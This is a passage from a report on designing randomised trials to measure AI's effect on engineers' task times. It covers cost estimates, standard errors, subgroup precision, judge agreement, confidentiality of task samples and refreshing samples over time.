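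| Work in unfamiliar code or shared systems | 20% | 9.6 | 10 |

Two engineers do each task, and a coin toss decides which one uses AI. If tasks take six hours on average with or without AI, the 48 tasks require 48 × 2 × 6 = 576 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial, that costs $86,400. METR's later rate of $50 would reduce this to $28,800, but might make more engineers refuse to work without AI.

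These figures leave out the cost of processors, preparation and review. If preparing each task and judging both results takes another four hours, that adds $28,800 at the higher rate. Preparation can take much longer. Each of PaperBench's marking schemes took an expert several full days to create.

To get an overall result, researchers divide total hours with AI by total hours without it for each of the four groups. They then combine the ratios with the weighting formula from the previous section, using each group's exact share of hours instead of its rounded number of tasks.

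The result would still be quite uncertain. On Google's task, the logarithms of different engineers' times had a standard deviation of about 0.67. If that holds here, and AI's effect varies between tasks with the standard deviation of 0.4 assumed earlier, the standard error of the average effect on the logarithmic scale is roughly

√((2 × 0.67² + 0.4²) ÷ 48) ≈ 0.15

If the sample showed a 20% saving, the 95% range would run from about 40% less time to 7% more. Halving the width of that range on the logarithmic scale would take four times as many tasks and cost $345,600. Researchers could narrow the range more cheaply by giving each engineer several tasks in both conditions and correcting for differences in individual speed.

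The sample gives much less precise estimates for any one type of work. With only seven tasks, the range for new tools and scripts would extend from less than half the observed ratio to more than double it. Finer groups would make this worse, because splitting work into short and long, familiar and unfamiliar, and two types gives eight groups with an average of six tasks each. Researchers who need a separate estimate for one group have to add tasks to it and give each of its tasks less weight in the total.

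### Realism, secrecy and change

Realistic tasks are harder to repeat. A snapshot of a project lets several people start from the same files, but it can't reproduce a colleague's passing remark or that week's competition for processors. Open-ended work also needs human judges, who may disagree. When METR had solutions to its internal issues graded, contractors' scores correlated with one another at 0.5 to 0.6, and maintainers' scores at about 0.9. People who know the project can therefore make realistic tasks fairly repeatable, but their time is expensive and they may recognise a colleague's work.

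Confidentiality makes a sample more representative but harder for outsiders to check. CoBench can use Anthropic's real messages and logs because they stay in-house. METR doesn't publish most of HCAST, to keep the tasks out of models' training data. But readers can't tell whether a confidential sample omits the work that AI does badly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows why outside access matters. METR examined non-public material behind Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk was very low, and found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

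Without publishing its code, a company could release its sampling rules, the hours in each group, the reasons for exclusions and the time ratio for every task. It could also let an outside reviewer compare a random selection of tasks with the original records. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they could see how much of the work the sample covers.

A fixed sample of tasks gradually stops representing the job, because engineers hand some work to AI and take on projects they wouldn't have attempted before. Replacing the tasks keeps the sample current but makes results from different years hard to compare. Anthropic faced a mild form of this when it added problems to CoBench and warned that the new scores weren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

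Researchers could replace half of the 48 tasks each year. Repeating the other 24 with different engineers would show how newer tools change the time needed for the same work, and the 24 new tasks would show how much time AI saves on the team's current work. If AI saves far more time on the new tasks than on the old ones, the team has probably moved towards work that AI speeds up more, and managers would have to judge separately how much that work is worth.
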